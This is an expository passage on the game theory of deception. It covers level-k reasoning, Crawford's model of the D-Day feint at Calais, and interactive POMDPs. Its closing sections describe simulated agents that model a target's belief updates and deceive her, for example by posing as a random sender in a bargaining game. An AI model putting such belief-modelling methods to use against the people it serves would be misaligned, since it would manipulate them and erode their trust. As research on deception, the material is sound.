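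*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* poses this as a problem about a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the two biases were equally likely at the start, the right conclusion about the coin's bias depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

| The speaker's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
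|---|---|
| Choose three flips in advance and report them | 89% |
| Report three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head and no tails | 6% |

A target who knows the rule can do these sums. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no computer can always do the equivalent, even if the speaker's rule is simple. Demski considers a target who trusts the speaker to say only true things. She never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. She also gives some chance to the speaker reciting each list of statements that a computer could generate. Demski concludes that no computer can calculate such a target's beliefs.

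To see why, suppose the speaker starts reciting the theorems of arithmetic, one after another. At the start, the target gave some chance to his reciting them all, and after enough theorems she thinks this more likely than not. For any given theorem, she then gives a probability above one-half to his eventually reaching it. Because she trusts him, she must already give each theorem a probability above one-half, including those he hasn't reached. She must also give every statement that arithmetic disproves a probability below one-half, since its negation is a theorem. Her probabilities therefore separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which logicians have shown that no computer can do.

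The speaker in this argument is easy to predict, since a short program could generate his list, but it is hard to draw every conclusion that follows from trusting him. This difficulty depends on a speaker who might go on forever and cover all of arithmetic, and a buyer who hears a dozen claims about a box does not face such a speaker. She can also relax one of the argument's conditions, for example by considering fewer kinds of speaker. Her more pressing problem is usually that she doesn't know what rule the speaker is following.

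### Fitting endless beliefs into a small table

The main reply to these arguments is that an agent doesn't have to work through the levels one at a time. In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi proposed giving each player a type that specifies the player's beliefs about the other players' types. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Alice has one possible type and Bob has two.

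| Type | Beliefs about the other player |
|---|---|
| Alice | 50% that Bob is the first type and goes left; 40% that he is the second type and goes left; 10% that he is the second type and goes right |
| Bob, first type | Certain that Alice goes up |
| Bob, second type | 20% that Alice goes up; 80% that she goes down |

The three rows of the table determine beliefs at every level. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob will go left. She also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is certain she will go up, and a 50 per cent chance that he thinks she will go up with a probability of only 20 per cent. Both of his types are sure that she has the one type in the table, so he knows what she thinks of him, she knows that he knows, and so on without end.

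Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that one very large type space contains all the others, so probabilistic beliefs of every depth fit into a single consistent object. No such object exists for the standard models of knowledge. The large space doesn't help a real agent because it is infinite. A small table of types fits in memory, but it rules out every belief it doesn't list. If Alice's table lists two types for Bob and he is of a third, she can reason about his beliefs to every depth and still be wrong.

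An equilibrium is similarly compact because it is a fixed point, where the players' best replies stop changing. Players can sometimes reach one by learning. Albrecht and Stone describe fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player assumes the other will keep making each move as often as in the past. In the poker hand, Bob bluffs while Alice has mostly folded. Once bluffs make up more than a third of his bets, she starts to call, and once she has called more than half of his bets, he stops bluffing. In zero-sum games for two players, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium. Neither player needs more than depth 1. But a deceiver who knew Alice was learning this way could predict when she would fold.

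### Limited belief in other people's rationality

Reasoning can also stop because there is nothing more to conclude. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) studies groups in which players believe that some, but not all, of the others are rational. Shi and Naumov represent these beliefs as a diagram with arrows between players. Two adults who believe in each other's rationality, and believe that the other believes it, need only two points with arrows in both directions. Shi and Naumov also give a method for shrinking any such diagram to the smallest one that represents the same beliefs.

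Their example is a small version of Nagel's guessing game, in which three players name whole numbers from 1 to 10 and each aims for two-thirds of the average of the other two. Common belief in everyone's rationality again lowers the guesses to the smallest number, here 1. Suppose two players are adults who think the third, a child, might name any number. As they reason, their highest reasonable guess falls from 7 to 6 to 5, and further reasoning doesn't lower it. If the child is a prodigy and realizes that they underestimate her, she can narrow her choice to 1, 2 or 3. If she wrongly thinks they recognize her talent, she names 1.

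Even with unlimited time, Alice could not work out how often Bob bluffs in the poker hand by reasoning about rationality alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, common belief in rationality doesn't ensure that players reach an equilibrium. It only lets them repeatedly discard options that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. In this hand, each option is best against some way of playing, so neither player can discard anything. This is a problem for the view that rational targets cannot be systematically fooled, since that view assumes Alice has the correct bluffing rate.

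### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein's email game of 1989 shows that reasoning even to a very great depth can lead to a different answer from reasoning to the end. In a version with simple numbers, Alice and Bob each decide whether to stay or go. Staying is right on four days in five and going on the rest.

| Choices | Payoffs when staying is right | Payoffs when going is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 2 each | 0 each |
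| Both go | 0 each | 2 each |
| One stays, one goes | 1 for staying, −3 for going | 1 for staying, −3 for going |

Only Alice sees what kind of day it is. On days when going is the right choice, her computer emails Bob's, Bob's computer sends a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many emails their own computer has sent.

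If it were common knowledge that going was right, both could go and get 2. But with the emails, Alice and Bob should stay no matter how many messages get through. When staying is right, Alice does better by staying whatever Bob does. If Bob receives nothing, staying is almost certainly right, so he stays too. If Alice's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either her email or his reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because his reply could be lost only if hers had arrived. If hers got lost, he stays. Going would therefore give her at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.5, so she stays. Bob faces the same odds if his computer has sent one email and received no answer, so he stays too. The same argument applies to every number of emails.

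When going is right, the computers send a hundred emails on average. Alice and Bob typically know that going is right, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, yet they both stay and get nothing.

Players who reason less can do better. In the level-k model, if a player at depth 0 goes whenever he knows that going is right, then at depth 10 each player goes once his own computer has sent six emails. When going is right, both players go about nine times in ten, and they then get 2 each. The example shows that stopping their reasoning early need not be a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a target would gain by doing so against a deceiver, because Alice and Bob want the same thing here.

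### Stopping without being exploited

The arguments from limited resources and from logic show that an agent who reasons about another mind level by level has to stop somewhere, but an opponent who reasons further can't necessarily take advantage of her. If Alice calls half of Bob's bets at random, as in equilibrium, he wins three-quarters of the pot on average however often he bluffs. She can do this without modeling him, and he couldn't raise his average even with a perfect model of her.

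Chess programs long relied on a similar principle called minimax, which Albrecht and Stone describe as choosing moves against a foolproof opponent. However, minimax doesn't take advantage of mistakes. If Bob never bluffed, Alice could hold him to half the pot by always folding. Calling half the time would cost her a quarter of the pot more than that. Researchers turned to modelling opponents partly because real players have weaknesses like Bob's.

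Alice's protection also requires her to know the rules, the payoffs and every available move, and to find a safe strategy, which may take too much computation in a larger game. If she instead stops at depth 1 and acts on the belief that Bob rarely bluffs, she loses this protection, and he can deceive her by reasoning only one step further.

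## The view that one step further than the target is enough

If the target reasons through only a limited number of steps, the deceiver just has to work out how many and take one more. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, used this idea to explain how the dummy army before D-Day could fool an enemy who had good reason to ignore it.

### The feint at Calais

According to Donovan's *Strategic Deception* (2002), the Allied leaders decided in late 1943 to invade France the following year and to support the invasion with a large deception campaign. Calais was the obvious place to land because the Channel is narrowest there, which meant a short crossing for ships and more time over the beaches for fighter aircraft. For the same reason, the Germans had their strongest fixed defences there, along with most of their armoured divisions in France, according to HistoryNet.

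In Operation Fortitude South, the Allies pretended to gather an army in south-east England, opposite Calais. They used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and German spies they had turned into double agents. On 6 June 1944, they landed in Normandy. English Heritage explains that they also wanted the Germans to take this landing for a diversion, so that German troops would stay near Calais waiting for the main attack.

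Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex, but sees a second puzzle here besides the Germans' willingness to heed an enemy. If the Allies expected the trick to work, they could have feinted at Normandy and taken Calais, which was the more valuable target.

His model reduces the invasion to a small game. The attacker sends a costless message naming Calais or Normandy, then chooses where to attack while the defender chooses where to guard. The attacker gains 1 if he attacks an undefended Normandy, a larger amount a if he attacks an undefended Calais, and nothing if the defender guards the place he attacks. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. When a is 1.4, the attacker's gains are as follows.

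| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | 0 | 1.4 |
| Attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

In the standard equilibrium, the defender ignores the message, as in any cheap talk between enemies. If the attacker strikes Calais with probability p, the defender expects to lose ap by leaving Calais open and 1 − p by leaving Normandy open. These losses are equal when p = 1/(1 + a), or about 42 per cent. She guards Normandy with the same probability, and the attacker earns a/(1 + a) on average, or 0.583. He attacks Calais, the better target, less than half the time because she guards it more than half the time. Nobody is fooled, so this equilibrium explains neither puzzle.

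Feints can occur in equilibrium if messages use up resources. Hendricks and McAfee analysed D-Day as a game in which the attacker divides a fixed force between two places and the defender sees an unreliable sign of the split. The attacker sometimes sends troops to the place he won't attack, and this sometimes works. But Crawford objects in his slides for *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001) that inflatable tanks cost far less than real divisions. Hendricks and McAfee also treat the two places as interchangeable, so their analysis can't explain why the feint was at Calais.

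### Truth-tellers, liars, believers and inverters

Crawford's alternative is a level-k model that starts from the literal meaning of the message. At depth 0 the attacker tells the truth and the defender believes what she hears, and the deeper types follow from these two. The numbering here follows *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) and differs slightly from Crawford's original.

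| Depth | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes |
| 1 | Lies, expecting her to believe him | Believes, expecting the truth |
| 2 | Lies, expecting her to believe him | Inverts, expecting a lie |
| 3 | Tells the truth, expecting her to invert it | Inverts, expecting a lie |
| 4 | Tells the truth, expecting her to invert it | Believes, expecting the truth |
| 5 | Lies, expecting her to believe him | Believes, expecting the truth |

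A defender who inverts a message acts on its opposite, for example by guarding Normandy after hearing "Calais". The pattern repeats every four depths, so Crawford sorts all the naive attackers into truth-tellers and liars, and all the naive defenders into believers and inverters. He assumes that nobody is really at depth 0, which is only the starting point for other players' reasoning.

Every naive attacker expects his message to fool the defender, so he always attacks Calais, the better prize. A liar says "Normandy" because he expects to be believed, while a truth-teller says "Calais" because he expects the defender to conclude that he is going to Normandy.

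Crawford then adds sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and respond as well as possible to both the naive players and each other. No player can see the opponent's type.

### When most players are naive

Suppose 40 per cent of attackers are truth-tellers, 40 per cent are liars and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Among defenders, 50 per cent are believers, 20 per cent are inverters and 30 per cent are sophisticated.

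A sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" knows that she isn't facing a liar. In the worst case for her, every sophisticated attacker says "Calais" and then goes to Normandy. The chance that she faces a truth-teller on his way to Calais is then 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. She expects to lose 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 if she guards Calais and 2/3 × 1.4 = 0.93 if she guards Normandy, so she guards Calais. If she hears "Normandy", the calculation is the same with liars in place of truth-tellers, so she still guards Calais.

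A sophisticated attacker can work this out. He has four plans to choose from.

| Message | Attack | Defenders who guard the wrong place | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 |

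His best plan is to feint at Calais and attack Normandy, as the Allies did. It earns him 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the next best plan and 0.583 in the standard equilibrium.

This is one possible answer to both puzzles. A sophisticated defender leaves Normandy open because most attackers are naive and head for Calais, and she accepts an occasional defeat in Normandy to stop them. A sophisticated attacker gives up the better prize because he can't draw the sophisticated defender away from Calais. He could take Calais only from believers, who are half of all defenders, but he can take Normandy from four in five.

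Sophisticated players don't need to reason very far to find these strategies. In the example, the defender's best choice is the same whatever sophisticated attackers do, so the reasoning ends after two steps. According to the 2001 slides, equilibria of this kind, in which neither sophisticated player randomises, take at most three steps.

Someone who stays only one step ahead of a believer does nearly as well. A liar earns 0.7 on average without knowing anything about the mix of types, while a truth-teller, who misjudges most defenders, earns only 0.28. Believers lose 0.76 on average, inverters 0.56 and sophisticated defenders 0.2.

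The sophisticated defender sometimes loses, but she isn't deceived. Before hearing anything, she puts the chance of an attack on Normandy at 20 per cent. The feint raises her estimate to 33 per cent, which is closer to the truth, while the believer becomes certain that the attack will come at Calais. Crawford concludes that rational players in such cases exploit the others "but are not themselves fooled". The model is therefore compatible with the view that a fully rational target cannot be systematically fooled. In the model, however, the presence of naive attackers can make a rational defender leave a gap, which a sophisticated attacker can then use.

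Attacking Normandy is the better plan only if a times the share of believers, plus the share of inverters, is less than 1. In the example, this sum is 0.9. If believers rose to 60 per cent and sophisticated defenders fell to 20 per cent, it would be 1.04, and the attacker would do better to feint at Normandy and attack Calais, for an average gain of 0.84 instead of 0.8. The 2001 slides call this "reverse Fortitude". If there are three believers for every inverter, reverse Fortitude requires believers to make up more than 58 per cent of defenders, which Crawford thinks may be less realistic. Crawford and colleagues later wrote that sophisticated attackers never choose the more valuable target in an equilibrium without randomising, but the original conditions allow it when believers are this common.

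### When sophisticated players are common

Suppose instead that 80 per cent of players on each side are sophisticated. Of all attackers, 10 per cent are truth-tellers and 10 per cent are liars, and of all defenders, 15 per cent are believers and 5 per cent are inverters.

The feint at Calais no longer works. If every sophisticated attacker said "Calais" and went to Normandy, eight in nine attackers who said "Calais" would be heading for Normandy. A sophisticated defender would expect to lose 0.89 by guarding Calais and only 0.16 by guarding Normandy, so she would switch to Normandy. She would respond similarly to any other predictable plan.

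In equilibrium, the sophisticated players randomise in proportions that offset the naive players' habits. The naive attackers all go to Calais, so sophisticated attackers go there only 27 per cent of the time, keeping the total at the usual 42 per cent. Sophisticated defenders guard Normandy 46 per cent of the time after hearing "Calais" and 33 per cent of the time after hearing "Normandy", which compensates for believers outnumbering inverters. The attacker now earns 0.583 on average, whatever he says and wherever he goes.

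Believers are no worse off than anyone else. A believer still follows the message exactly, but an attack on Calais now follows each message 42 per cent of the time, so she loses 0.583 on average, as she would with any other policy. She doesn't need to understand the game, because the sophisticated defenders would punish attackers who tried to exploit her.

This protection requires the naive attackers to be a minority. If more than 42 per cent of attackers went to Calais out of habit, the share going there would stay above 42 per cent even if every sophisticated attacker avoided it. An individual believer also can't make the rest of the population sophisticated, so her protection depends on who else happens to be in it.

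### Going one step too far

A deceiver who reasons too far can fail as badly as one who doesn't reason far enough. Crawford illustrates this with an episode from *Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese historical novel by Luo Guanzhong. General Cao Cao is fleeing from General Kongming and can take the easy Main Road or the rough Huarong Road. Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao sees the smoke and recalls a maxim from military texts: "A show of force is best where you are weak." He decides the fires are a trick, takes the Huarong Road and rides into the ambush.

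Kongming deceived Cao Cao with a true message. Crawford and colleagues place Cao Cao at depth 2, because he expected a lie, and Kongming at depth 3, because he expected Cao Cao to expect a lie. The next table shows what would have happened at other depths if Kongming had lit the same fires and then chosen where to wait.

| Kongming's depth | Where he waits | Cao Cao at depth 1 believes the fires and takes the Main Road | Cao Cao at depth 2 distrusts the fires and takes the Huarong Road |
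|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Huarong Road | Escape | Capture |
| 1 or 2 | Main Road | Capture | Escape |
| 3 or 4 | Huarong Road | Escape | Capture |
| 5 or 6 | Main Road | Capture | Escape |

The double bluff works only because Cao Cao has read the military texts. A general at depth 1 would have seen smoke on the Huarong Road, avoided it and escaped. A Kongming two steps deeper than this general would wait by the smoke and miss him, as would a Kongming one step shallower than him. Against the Cao Cao of the novel, depth 4 would have worked as well as depth 3, but at depth 5 Kongming would have assumed that Cao Cao would see through the double bluff, and so waited on the wrong road.

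Oddly, the deceiver in this story also chose the less valuable of two possible victories, as the Allies did on D-Day. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* (Crawford, 2005) values a capture at 2 for Kongming and the comfort of the Main Road at 1 for either general, so catching Cao Cao was worth 2 on the Huarong Road and would have been worth 3 on the Main Road. A general at depth 3 would have lit his fires on the Main Road and waited there, expecting Cao Cao to distrust them. The presence of sophisticated players explains Kongming's choice, as it did the Allies'. If most pursuers want the Main Road, a sophisticated fugitive will avoid it whatever he sees, and a sophisticated pursuer will wait on the other road and light the fires that send the most common kind of naive fugitive there too.

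An observer can't always tell which of these mistakes a target has made. The Germans may have believed the dummy army because they were at depth 1, or because they were at depth 4 and expected a double bluff that the Allies never attempted. Crawford describes the second possibility as inverting the message one time too many.

The penalty for overshooting is smaller in the cognitive hierarchy model, where a deep reasoner assumes that opponents are a mix of all the shallower types. With an average depth of 1.5, an attacker at depth 3 expects 69 per cent of defenders to be at depth 0 or 1 and to believe him, so he still lies. Crawford and colleagues prefer the level-k model partly because they think it realistic that being too clever can be as harmful as not being clever enough.

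### Where the shares of types come from

One objection is that Crawford's results follow from the shares he chooses for the various types. In one of his two replies, Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, argues that people's depths of reasoning in experiments come from a fairly stable distribution, mostly between one and three steps. This narrows the possibilities, but a modest shift within that range still changes which message the deceiver should send, because defenders at depth 1 believe the message and those at depths 2 and 3 invert it.

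Crawford's other reply is that the shares of sophisticated and naive players may stabilize on their own. When sophisticated players are rare, they do better than naive ones, so more people should become sophisticated. Once they are so common that both types do equally well, nobody gains by changing. Some naive players would then remain permanently, especially if sophistication takes effort. But at that point deception no longer gives an advantage, so the reply supports the existence of naive players better than it supports the feint.

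A simpler model suggests that the shares may never settle. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models senders who see a coin toss and report it truthfully or falsely, and receivers who believe the report or act on its opposite. Each player occasionally compares results with someone in the same role and may copy that person if they did better. Lying spreads when more than half of the receivers believe, and belief declines when more than half of the senders lie. In a very large population, the shares of liars and believers cycle indefinitely. If both start at 60 per cent and both sides have equal amounts at stake, each share swings between 36 and 64 per cent.

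In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side. For instance, every sender might end up lying and every receiver believing, so that the senders always win. Vieira and Fontanari found that the side with less at stake is more likely to win. That side changes more slowly, so the other side tends to settle on one strategy first, and the slower side can then exploit that strategy.

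These players only copy each other and don't work out what the others will do, so the model doesn't refute Crawford's suggestion about populations that include sophisticated players. It does show that past shares can be a poor guide to present ones. For an event like D-Day, the shares can only represent the Allies' uncertainty about a single German command, because there is no population to observe.

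### Why naive players start from the literal meaning

Critics can also ask why naive players should behave as Crawford says. Every higher depth in the ladder depends on depth 0, and he doesn't always define it the same way. In games without messages, he usually assumes that players at depth 0 choose at random. In games with messages, he assumes that they tell the truth or believe what they are told.

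Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, show how much the model's predictions depend on how depth 0 behaves. They still assume that each player expects a shallower opponent, but they let depth 0 behave in any way. They prove that the model then rules out only actions that would be a mistake under every possible belief about the opponent. In the invasion game, as in the poker hand, there are no such actions, so the model predicts nothing about D-Day, however deep the players are.

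Crawford defends the starting point on psychological grounds, arguing that people first work out what a message literally means, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then consider why the enemy sent it. Cao Cao reasoned this way, since he had to understand what the fires were meant to signal before he could decide to do the opposite. Other researchers assume that defenders at depth 0 respond at random, but this makes little difference, because if attackers at depth 0 tell the truth, defenders at depth 1 will believe them in either case.

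The evidence on starting points is mixed. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, inferred players' reasoning from their messages to teammates. In Nagel's guessing game, people's beliefs about players at depth 0 matched what such players did. In a version of a game where players try to undercut each other by exactly one, the beliefs differed from the behaviour, and neither fitted the usual assumption. Neither game involves deceptive messages, but the second result suggests that a deceiver can misjudge even a target at depth 0.

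Liu and Ziegler also question what depth means. A defender may be at depth 1 because she can't reason any further, or because she thinks the attacker is too simple to lie. The model treats these cases alike, but the two defenders could respond very differently to a warning. The one who thought the attacker was simple can change her mind and invert his messages, which would ruin a plan that depended on her believing them.

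### Knowing which depth is common

The deceiver therefore needs to know whether the target is more likely to believe a message or invert it. He doesn't need to know her exact depth, because defenders at depths 1, 4 and 5 all believe and respond to the same lie.

In the example, if the attacker feints at Calais and goes to Normandy, but the shares of believers and inverters are the reverse of what he expected, he earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. This is less than the 0.583 he could have earned by randomising. If every defender were an inverter, he would earn nothing.

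If he does not know which kind of defender is more common, he can choose his message by tossing a coin and still attack Normandy. Half of the naive defenders and all of the sophisticated ones will then be in the wrong place, for an average gain of 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, which is still more than 0.583. Part of his advantage therefore comes from knowing that other attackers tend to attack Calais, which keeps sophisticated defenders there. He would lose this part if sophisticated attackers became common.

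The Allies had broken German codes, so they could learn what the Germans believed from intercepted messages, an operation known as ULTRA, instead of deducing it from how deeply the Germans reasoned. *Fortitude South*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how these intercepts confirmed that the deception was working. Field Marshal von Rundstedt cited reports from Garbo, the most successful of the double agents, that supported the belief that Calais was the main target.

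The Germans also already expected the invasion at Calais, according to HistoryNet, so the Allies only had to reinforce that expectation rather than change their minds. In the model, sophisticated defenders guard Calais with or without a feint, and some of the real defenders might have done the same. Fortitude is good evidence that deception between open enemies can succeed, but weaker evidence that this deception succeeded because the Allies were exactly one step ahead.

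## The view that a deceiver can simulate the target's belief updates cheaply

A deceiver who meets the same target many times can model how she in particular changes her mind, instead of guessing her depth of reasoning from what is typical of people. He can test each trick on the model first and use the one that works best. The model can require little computation because the reasoning it copies is limited.

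### The argument from repeated play

Suppose Bob and Alice play many hands of poker, and Alice sees Bob's cards after each one, even when she has folded. Bob could follow a simple rule, such as acting confident whenever his hand is weak. Alice will soon notice that he acts confident when his hand is weak, and the rule will start to work against him. He could favour tricks that reveal as little as possible about the rule, but she would still learn something from each hand.

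Bob could instead rely on a feel for the game that is too complicated for Alice to work out. But Alice can see that she is losing and change how she makes decisions. Bob developed his instincts against the way she used to play, and he can adjust them only by playing many more hands.

If Bob can run a model of Alice, he can keep up with such changes. He gives the model the evidence she has just received to predict her response. When the model predicts that she will start to distrust confidence, he starts to act confident with strong hands. He can also look ahead and skip a bluff that would make her harder to fool later. The conjecture is that only this method keeps working for as long as the game lasts.

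Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it rests on several assumptions. Alice must get information that Bob doesn't control, such as a look at his cards, because otherwise she might never discover that he is fooling her. Bob must know what that information is, or he can't give it to the model. The model must also predict how her way of reasoning will change, which is harder than predicting what she will do if it stays the same.

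All of this holds in a simple example. Suppose Alice learns by fictitious play, so she expects Bob to bluff as often as he has so far. She starts as if she had already seen ten bets, two of them bluffs. Calling is profitable only if more than a third of his bets are bluffs, so she folds. If Bob bets every hand, then after four strong hands and four weak ones her count is six bluffs in 18 bets, which is exactly a third. One more bluff makes it seven in 19, and she begins to call.

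If Bob keeps the same record, he knows when this will happen. Once Alice starts calling, he bets only his strong hands. After two such bets, the record is seven in 21, and she goes back to folding. He wins the pot on every hand while she is folding. While she is calling, he wins two pots with each strong hand and nothing with each weak one, which also averages one pot per hand.

| When Bob bets a weak hand | What Alice ends up doing | Bob's average winnings |
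|---|---|---|
| Never | Folding | 0.5 |
| Always | Calling | 0.5 |
| Half the time, at random | Either | 0.75 |
| Only when his model of her folds | Switching back and forth | 1 |

Bob's model of Alice consists of two running totals, so it takes almost no computation. However, the table also contains a counterexample to the conjecture. Bob can follow a simple rule of betting half of his weak hands at random, and Alice can't exploit it even if she learns it perfectly. A model is therefore not the only method that keeps working in this game, though it earns Bob a quarter of the pot more per hand than the rule does.

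### A state that includes another agent

Most targets are harder to copy than this. A more general method starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that must plan without seeing everything that matters. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions to maximize expected total reward. A plain POMDP treats other agents as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, makes them part of the state instead.

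In their interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), Bob assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of Alice. The model may be a simple rule, such as choosing at random, or a full type, in which case Bob predicts her actions by assuming that she acts rationally on her beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can observe or alter another agent's model directly. Bob can change Alice's beliefs only by doing something whose effects she will observe. This assumption rules out what they call "mind control", including cases like the operation on Ben's brain.

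Suppose Bob has acted and then observed o. His new probability for the state s′ together with the model m′ is proportional to

Σ b(s, m) × P(a | m) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(o | s′, a) × P(m′ | m, a, s′).

The sum covers every earlier state s, every earlier model m and every action a that Alice could have taken. The first factor, b(s, m), is Bob's old belief. The next three are the chance that Alice would do a if m described her, the chance that the world would then move to s′, and the chance that Bob would observe o there. The last factor is the chance that Alice observed something that turned m into m′. To calculate it, Bob has to simulate her belief update once for each observation she might have made.

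The paper's example has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1. A listener hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time, and can also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. At the start neither agent knows where the tiger is, and Bob knows that Alice doesn't know.

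Bob listens. To predict what Alice will do, he solves her decision problem and finds that someone who assigns each door a probability of 50 per cent should listen too. One growl will then raise her probability for one of the doors to 85 per cent. Bob hears a growl from the left and no creak, so he updates his beliefs as follows.

| Tiger | Alice's probability for left | Bob's probability before the growl | Bob's probability after the growl |
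|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 15% | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 85% | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Bob now thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the tiger is on the left, and a 74.5 per cent chance that Alice favours the left. He is less sure of her belief than of the tiger's location because she may have misheard.

Tracking Alice's beliefs improves his predictions of her actions. An agent that treats her as noise expects her to open each door with a probability of 10 per cent at every step. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that models her has heard one growl and has two steps left, and it puts the chances that she opens the two doors at only 0.9 and 2.5 per cent. Better predictions raise the value of his plans, provided he plans more than one step ahead.

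In the tiger game, Bob needs only depth 1 because Alice's beliefs are about the tiger, and neither player is misleading the other. To influence what she believes about him, he needs depth 2, where he models her as trying to work out his type.

### What makes the simulation affordable

No computer can solve an I-POMDP exactly if its nested beliefs have no end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a fixed depth. This limit matters little to a deceiver if the target reasons only to a shallow depth. Against a target at depth 1, a deceiver at depth 2 already represents every step of her reasoning, and going deeper would use more computation to simulate reasoning that she doesn't do.

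A short list of types reduces the computation even further. If Alice thinks Bob must be one of three types, her beliefs about him are three probabilities. Each time he acts, he can calculate her updated beliefs with three multiplications and a division. Choosing an action is harder, because he has to consider how she might respond over many rounds.

Random sampling helps with both tasks. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces exact beliefs with collections of samples. Each of Bob's samples describes a possible state of the world and a model of Alice, whose belief is also a collection of samples. After every step, the program predicts Alice's action in each sample, draws something she might have observed and updates her belief. It then copies the samples that fit Bob's own observation well and drops those that fit badly,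 so the computation concentrates on possibilities that are still plausible.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sampled the futures that Bob plans for. If Bob considers two sampled outcomes per hand in the five-hand poker game, rather than all four, he examines about 3,000 sequences at depth 2 instead of 1.05 million, and about 277,000 at depth 3 instead of 1.07 billion.

Even with sampling, the computation grows exponentially with depth. Each further level multiplies it by 93 in the sampled version of the poker game, compared with 1,023 in the full version. The number of nested beliefs also grows exponentially, so 100 samples at each of three levels make a million in all. Sampling can also miss rare events, and the paper's bounds on the resulting error cover only one level of nesting, while a deceiver at depth 2 needs two. Sampling therefore makes shallow simulation practical, but very deep simulation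 remains out of reach.

### Passing for a random sender

Alon and colleagues used these methods to simulate deception in a bargaining game in the 2026 version of *ℵ-IPOMDP*. In each of the game's 12 rounds, Bob receives one unit of money and offers Alice a share of it, in tenths. If she accepts, they divide the money as he proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Alice is at depth 1 and expects one of three kinds of sender, none of which has a model of her. The first is random and equally likely to make any offer. The other two are self-interested. One wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself, and the other at least 0.5. Both prefer to offer little but will raise an offer she has turned down.

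The receiver should reject low offers from a self-interested sender until it won't offer more. She should accept any offer from a random sender, because its next offer will be random whatever she does.

Bob is self-interested but reasons at depth 2, so he can simulate all of this. He wants Alice to think his offers are random. She assumes that a self-interested sender makes each offer with a probability proportional to exp(u/0.1), where u is the amount the sender would keep above its minimum. Each extra tenth offered divides the offer's probability by about 2.7. The two self-interested senders have the same probabilities for the first offer, because a sender's minimum reduces u by the same amount for every offer.

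Suppose Alice starts by giving the three kinds of sender equal probability. Random senders can offer anything from 0 to 1, and self-interested ones offer at least 0.1.

| Opening offer | Chance of it from a random sender | Chance of it from either self-interested sender | Alice's probability that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 63.2% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 91% |

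The last figure is 0.0909 ÷ (0.0909 + 2 × 0.0043), or about 0.91. If Alice would have accepted either offer, Bob gives up half a unit of money to produce this belief by opening with 0.6 instead of 0.1.

In the simulations, the deceiver opens with a fairly high offer and then cuts its offers sharply. Throughout all 12 rounds, Alice considers a random sender the most likely kind. Since a random sender makes every offer equally often, no run of low offers can rule one out. The deceiver keeps 40 per cent more than she expects if its minimum is 0.1, and 70 per cent more if its minimum is 0.5.

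These percentages compare the outcome with Alice's mistaken expectations. They don't show how much more Bob earns than he would by bargaining openly, which would be a better measure of what the deception is worth to him. Alon and colleagues report similar results for a zero-sum game in which only the deceiver knows which of two payoff tables applies.

The generous opening offer pays off only through Alice's beliefs. Alon and colleagues express this part of its value as a product:

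effect of Bob's policy on his later winnings = (effect of his policy on her belief) × (effect of her belief on her choices) × (effect of her choices on his winnings).

If any of these effects is zero, so is the product, and Bob has no reason to give money away at the start. For example, Alice might already be certain what kind of sender he is, or she might accept every offer regardless of what she believes.

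### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues use the bargaining game to illustrate a formal definition of deception, which has four conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | In the bargaining game |
|---|---|---|
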